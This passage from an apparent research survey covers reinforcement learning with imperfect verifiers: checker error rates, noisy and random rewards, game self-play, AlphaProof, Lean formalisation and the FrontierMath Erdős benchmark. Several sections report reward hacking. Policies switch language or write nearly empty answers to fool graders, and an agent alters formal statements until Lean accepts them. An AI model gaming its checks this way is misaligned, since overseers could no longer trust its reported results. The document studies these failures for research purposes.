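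The first row of the table comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues' *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). They collected 8,000 responses from four models and had GPT-4o label whether each one matched the reference. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on one of the harder datasets. They rejected a smaller share of correct answers from weaker models, so false negatives may become more common as a policy improves.

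Over 99% of the answers that these checkers accepted were correct, but they may still have accepted more than 1% of the wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a checker accepts 86% of its correct answers. If 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, the checker has accepted about 3.5% of the model's wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xu and colleagues of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. The false-negative rate is a different measure, the share of correct responses that were rejected. It would be about 28% if the checker had rejected half of all responses and accepted no wrong ones.

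The rates also depend on how the checker is configured. In an audit by Xin, also cited in the survey, four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a systematic false positive, in which a checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

### Graders that accept too much

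A model-based grader is a language model that reads a response and judges it against the reference. It handles unusual forms better but tends to accept too many wrong answers, as the MATH-500 figures in the table show. AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. It accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones.

Graders can do much worse on answers designed to fool them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, tested responses with no real content. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. A policy could learn to exploit these errors, but the figures don't estimate a grader's error rate in normal use, because an ordinary model would rarely give such answers.

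A grader's error rate can depend on which model it grades, even when no model is trained against it. The survey describes a grader that, without reference answers, accepted 32% of a weak model's incorrect responses and 83% of a strong model's. A strong model's mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

### Tests that wrong programs pass

Test suites for code reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, mainly found the first kind of error. Other audits have looked for the second.

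According to Gupta and Joshi, Liu and colleagues wrote 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%, depending on the number of attempts. The MBPP figure in the table comes from a similar comparison. However, about half of the programs that passed only the original tests turned out to be correct when inspected. The fuller tests had wrongly rejected these correct programs, so the true false-positive rate was lower than 15.3%.

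Rajan's audit, also in the survey, searched for weaknesses in SWE-bench Verified. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. With a single attempt, it found one for 18.4%. These figures measure how many tasks have a weakness that a search can find, not what share of an ordinary model's wrong patches would pass. Repairing the tests was also difficult, because 61.9% of the replacement tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

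### Training with random errors

To study random errors, researchers start with a verifier they trust and flip a known share of its rewards. Rad and colleagues did this while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. They defined J as the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. As they predicted, accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below zero.

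Their theory also predicts that noise doesn't change the final accuracy if J is positive, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others. Without noise, the average reward on the test problems rose from 0.487 to 0.890 late in training. Inverting the rewards of a whole group of responses 20% of the time lowered test performance by less than 1 point, and doing so 30% of the time lowered it by 2 points. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a larger loss is possible.

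Flipping rewards separately for each response did more damage. At a rate of only 10%, it lowered the best score by 3.6 points, and flipping individual test results lowered it by 4.6 points. The average reward for a response is the same whether the flips affect one response or a whole group, so the formula for random errors can't explain the difference.

GRPO compares responses within a group, which may explain this. Inverting all of a group's rewards reverses its update, so if this happens to 20% of groups, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. If a group has eight equally good responses, inverting all their rewards leaves the rewards equal and causes no update. Flipping each reward independently with probability 10% makes the rewards unequal 57% of the time, and the learner then updates on differences caused only by noise.

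Other experiments found larger losses. Gupta and Joshi report that, in tests by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty. Noise effectively strengthens that penalty, so theory predicts lower final accuracy. The runs also left out GRPO's usual clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

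Cai and colleagues injected 10% false positives and 20% false negatives into mathematics training. Both of their corrections outperformed uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. They then varied the false-negative rate by answer format, with 5% for some formats and 45% for others, and set the false-positive rate to 20% throughout, so J was positive for every format. Even so, uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

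This is a clear exception to the idea that noise only slows learning, but the noise may not be the whole cause. Both corrections assume constant error rates, which was false here, and both bypass GRPO's usual normalisation. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### When the reward is pure chance

If the reward is unrelated to correctness, J is zero and the theory predicts no systematic improvement. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues (2025), reports an apparent exception. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Plesner and colleagues note that Qwen models in the study could also learn from incorrect rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

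Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any real improvement must come from behaviour that the model could already produce and that training made more frequent.

Shao and colleagues think clipping caused the gain by amplifying Qwen's existing tendency to reason in a code-like style. If clipping limits the change in a token's probability to 20%, a token with probability 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but a token with probability 90% can never reach it, because no probability exceeds 100%. Clipping can therefore favour tokens that are already likely, even if the rewards are random.

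A second explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during pre-training. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, another study in the survey, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards brought stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal and that models outside the Qwen family can also improve. The paper acknowledges possible contamination in Qwen2.5-Math but argues that its training data don't overlap with that model's.

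*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the prompt also affects the results of training with random rewards. It trained an OLMo 2 model on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two versions gave sharply different results, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A model can't recognise a particular test problem in random tokens, so recalling training problems can't explain the difference, though memorised answers could still affect the final test.

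These results weaken some of the evidence that training tolerates noise. The survey cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards on 40% of questions were inverted. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. Because a related model can gain 21 points from random rewards, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the correct rewards on the other 60% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had inverted rewards.

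The problem is widespread, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) recommend treating results on contaminated benchmarks as tests of memory in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They also find that several published gains shrink or disappear when both models get the same prompts and number of attempts. A control run with random rewards would show how much of an improvement depends on correct feedback.

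### When the policy learns what the verifier accepts

Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new arithmetic questions, each a sum of several decimal numbers, and training an OLMo 3 model and a Qwen3 model on them. With an exact checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then added errors to the checker, one kind at a time.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
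|---|---|
| Flips 20% or 50% of rewards for correct answers, or for wrong ones, at random | Slower learning, with a similar final result in most runs |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar final result |
| Rejects all answers in English | Much slower learning at first |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stalls below the level reached with an exact checker |
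| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | Stalls, at 64.3% in one run |
| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | Falls almost to zero, 0.6% in one run |

The checker that rejected English had a false-negative rate near 100% at the start, but the policies learned to get around it. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to write responses that the language detector misclassified. The checker that accepted rough answers soon rewarded nearly every response, so its rewards gave little signal for improving the policy.

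The two words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of responses. Responses with the polite opening usually still contained correct arithmetic, while those that named the programming language tended to contain code, which the model couldn't run, followed by an invented result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain the pattern. Suppose 20% of all responses are correct, so the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4. If responses with the pattern are correct 40% of the time, their conditional advantage is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.5. If they are correct 10% of the time, it is −0.25.

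In tests with many three-token patterns, common patterns led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage disappeared before the policy could exploit them. Base-model coverage therefore matters for false positives as well as for correct answers.

Huang and colleagues observed the same kind of failure with a real grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics using a rule-based checker, with a 1.5-billion-parameter grader reviewing the answers the checker rejected. At regular checkpoints, they used GPT-4o to estimate the true reward on 1,000 training questions. The average benchmark score reached 57.3% with an off-the-shelf grader, compared with 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone.

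Fine-tuning the grader made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses but worse for training. After about 450 steps, the measured reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's estimate fell, because the policy had learned to submit answers with no meaningful content. The best checkpoint scored 55.6% before accuracy collapsed.

The off-the-shelf grader was also easy to fool, accepting 23.6% of nearly empty answers in a separate test, against 29.5% for the fine-tuned one, yet the policy didn't exploit this flaw. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find it. Chance may also have played a part, since Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A grader that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning was much harder to fool, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

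Plesner and colleagues saw a similar split in code training when a language model predicted the test results instead of running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the measured reward kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the true score reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. They did only one training run with each grader, and the experiment doesn't show which of the smaller grader's errors caused the decline.

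Some repeated false positives are harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite *When the Reward Suite is Leaky*, in which weak MBPP tests raised the measured training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. Over 800 steps, the policy didn't learn to produce more wrong programs that passed the tests.

Egashira and colleagues also alternated the faulty checker with the exact one. When they used the exact checker at every tenth step, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the pattern that the faulty checker rewarded, but it learned to combine that pattern with correct reasoning.

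## Evidence from games and formal proof

Most of the verifiers in those experiments made mistakes. Board games and formal proofs come closer to an exact reward, because the rules of a game determine who has won and a proof checker tests every step of a proof.

### Learning a game from its rules

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that until 2017 the strongest chess and shogi programs relied on rules of thumb specific to each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started from random play and was given only the rules. Within 24 hours of training, it reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go and beat a world-champion program in each. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had already learned Go in the same way.

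AlphaZero's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to look several moves ahead and pick a move. The program plays both sides and trains the network on the results. It uses no log of human games, so there is no dataset that has to cover good policies.

AlphaZero's starting policy had very poor coverage of strong play. If a strong player's 100 moves each come from 200 legal options, a random player reproduces the whole sequence about once in 10^230 games. AlphaZero could still learn because its opponent was always as weak as it was. In Go, where draws are rare, two equal players each win about half their games, so the reward separates better play from worse at every stage of training, unlike a combination lock, which gives no signal until it opens. The network also generalizes from one position to similar ones,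 and its estimate of who is winning serves as a rough process reward for unfinished games.

The learner has to generate all its own data. A game can take hundreds of moves but yields only a win, a draw or a loss, which is at most 1.6 bits of information about all the moves together. Many processors played games in parallel during the 24 hours, so the total computing time was longer. Training also has to start again for each game. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well, although the same design can learn both.

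### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a superhuman Go program that also learned mainly from self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to carry it out unaided.

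A perfect player that plays both colours equally often can't lose more than half its games, so KataGo was far from perfect, even though its reward was exact and correctly counted its losses. KataGo probably lost because self-play had rarely produced the positions in which it blundered, although the win rate alone doesn't prove this.

A hypothetical calculation shows how such a weakness could survive training. Suppose a kind of position comes up in one self-play game in 100,000, and the program always misplays it. Correcting the mistake would change the result of at most one game in 100,000, so training would give almost no reward for correcting it. An opponent who can force the position in every game makes it 100,000 times as common. The same ratio determined how far an audit of a verifier could be trusted, and the same problem arises with prompts that are much rarer in training than in use.

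Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained against their attack, with the missing positions added to their training games. A complete absence of data therefore can't explain why those versions still lost. They may have learned to handle particular positions without learning what the positions had in common.

Self-play is therefore weaker than the exploration the online guarantees assume. An optimistic learner tries a policy because it might be better than the current one. A program that plays only itself faces the moves it already rates highly, and may never try a strange move that would expose a mistake. The attackers' programs did search for such moves, using the same exact reward.

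### AlphaProof

A system learning to prove theorems has no opponent that starts out weak, so it needs another source of problems at the right level. AlphaProof gets them by translation. Google DeepMind described the system in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

AlphaProof combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every logical step. Training works as follows:

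1. A version of Google's Gemini model translates about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searches over possible proof steps for a proof of each statement or of its negation.
3. Lean checks the result, and each verified proof becomes training data that helps the model with harder problems.

Mistranslations do little harm during training. A statement that lost a condition in translation is still a mathematical problem, and Lean can check a proof of it as reliably as any other. If losing the condition makes the statement false, AlphaProof can learn from disproving it.

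At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof also kept training during the competition. It generated variations of each contest problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs it found until it could solve the original. Rute (2024), summarising an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, gives examples such as proving a statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some limit.

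This gets around the problem that a learner gets no update when every attempt fails. If the model can prove the statement for even numbers once in 100 attempts, it can learn from that success, which may raise its chance of solving the full problem from nearly zero to a useful level. This isn't guaranteed, because the proof for even numbers may use a trick that fails for odd ones.

It also takes a lot of computation. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's account doesn't include hardware figures, so the total computation per problem is unclear. Training beforehand covered millions of problems over several weeks.

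### The checker tests only the formal statement

People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand as a precaution against mistranslation. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A translation can drop a condition, change which numbers a claim applies to, or weaken the conclusion, so that a valid proof establishes a different theorem from the intended one. Lean will always accept such a proof, which is a false positive if r\* is 1 only for proofs of the intended theorem.

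In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 227 statements from university textbooks and had a GPT-5.2 agent translate them into Lean, with tools for searching the Lean library and reading Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed. Two language models then compared each of these with the original, and only 57.7% of all the translations passed both checks.

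The judging models were sometimes too strict. Human reviewers examined all 67 well-formed translations that the judges had rejected, and most reviewers agreed with the rejection in 54 cases. At least 27% of the translations that Lean accepted therefore had the wrong meaning.

Most of the agent's gain in well-formed translations came from Lean's error messages, but nearly half of that gain were translations that failed the check on meaning. The agent repaired its statements until Lean accepted them, sometimes by changing what they claimed. This resembles a policy learning what an imperfect verifier accepts, although no training took place.

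Newer models make far fewer of these errors. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, 83% of translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5 passed, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 working without tools. The judge rejected 54 well-formed translations by the two newer models, but a further review classified only four of them as real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 helped review these translations, including its own, and the review didn't cover the translations that the judge had accepted. But Zhang and colleagues had tested the review procedure beforehand, and it agreed with human verdicts about as well as another person did.

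Textbook theorems have standard wordings, but open problems can be ambiguous even as originally stated. AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that these nine statements belong to seven problems, four of which the system unambiguously resolved. For a fifth, the answer depended on the meaning of "density". The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under a second, but the claim remains open under a third. The other two are still open because the system settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

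The same system resolved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which a language model had translated into Lean. *OEIS Open* (2026), which turns these conjectures into a test for language models, says at least some of the translations are likely wrong. A proof therefore doesn't necessarily settle the original conjecture, but the translations can still be used to compare models because every model is tested on the same formal statements.

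### Open problems with a fixed budget

When the formal statement is right, a proof checker makes a solution easy to check, but someone still has to find one. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures how often current models can find solutions. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and has to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

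The checking is unusually strict. The model works in one isolated environment and only its Lean source code leaves it. In another, a program called Comparator compiles the submission and tests whether

- its theorem is identical to the trusted statement, including every definition on which that statement depends;
- it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms; and
- the Lean kernel accepts the whole proof when it checks it again from the start.

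These tests block known tricks, such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial or switching off the kernel's checks. They still rely on the kernel, Comparator and the isolation being sound. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that Lean surely has some bugs but expects false positives to be exceedingly rare. The formal statements are less certain. Volunteers and Google DeepMind's library supplied 50 of them, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. At the launch in September, Epoch AI was still looking for more experts to check them.

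Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures within the budget, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000 including the failed attempts. Because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, the limit for Astra's other attempts was actually about $550 each, nearly double the budget. The higher limit produced only one more solution, which cost $405 and didn't count towards the score.

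They also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. The table includes the attempts from the original run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
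| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | – |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, and most of that was spent on attempts that failed. Every attempt at two of the problems succeeded, as did half the attempts at problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. If the attempts were independent, 172 failures imply an average success rate below about 1.7% on the remaining problems, with 95% confidence. Individual problems could be much easier, because three failures on one problem are compatible with a success rate of over 60%.

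All of this is search at inference time. Lean's feedback guides the model within an attempt, but the model's parameters stay the same, and it carries nothing over to the next problem. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure what training with an exact reward can achieve. It does show that search takes a lot of compute even when checking takes very little. The lower bounds on search would lead us to expect this, although they concern worst cases and these problems may not be worst cases.

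Part of the price is for writing the proof in Lean, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the model lacked the idea. Epoch AI describes an earlier result by an OpenAI model on another Erdős problem. The ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a related benchmark of open problems that doesn't use formal proofs and instead runs a custom program on each proposed solution. It dropped two problems in July 2026 because their programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

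The score of 2 out of 68 soon looked like an underestimate of what AI could do. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by anyone, many of them in a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI had released earlier that month. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the commentator thezvi (2026) reports that an unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean proofs.

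A stronger model is the most likely reason for the increase, because it gives correct proofs a higher probability and so needs fewer attempts to find one. Better checking can't explain it, since the conjectures had not become any easier to check since August. The effort may also have been greater. According to thezvi, the model used an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution it found, but we can't compare that with Epoch AI's $300 without knowing the hardware and the time spent on failures. The cost of AlphaProof Nexus is also unclear. The news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) gives it as several hundred dollars for each Erdős problem solved. If AlphaProof Nexus spent as much on each of the 344 statements it failed to resolve, the cost per success, including failures, was about 39 times that amount.
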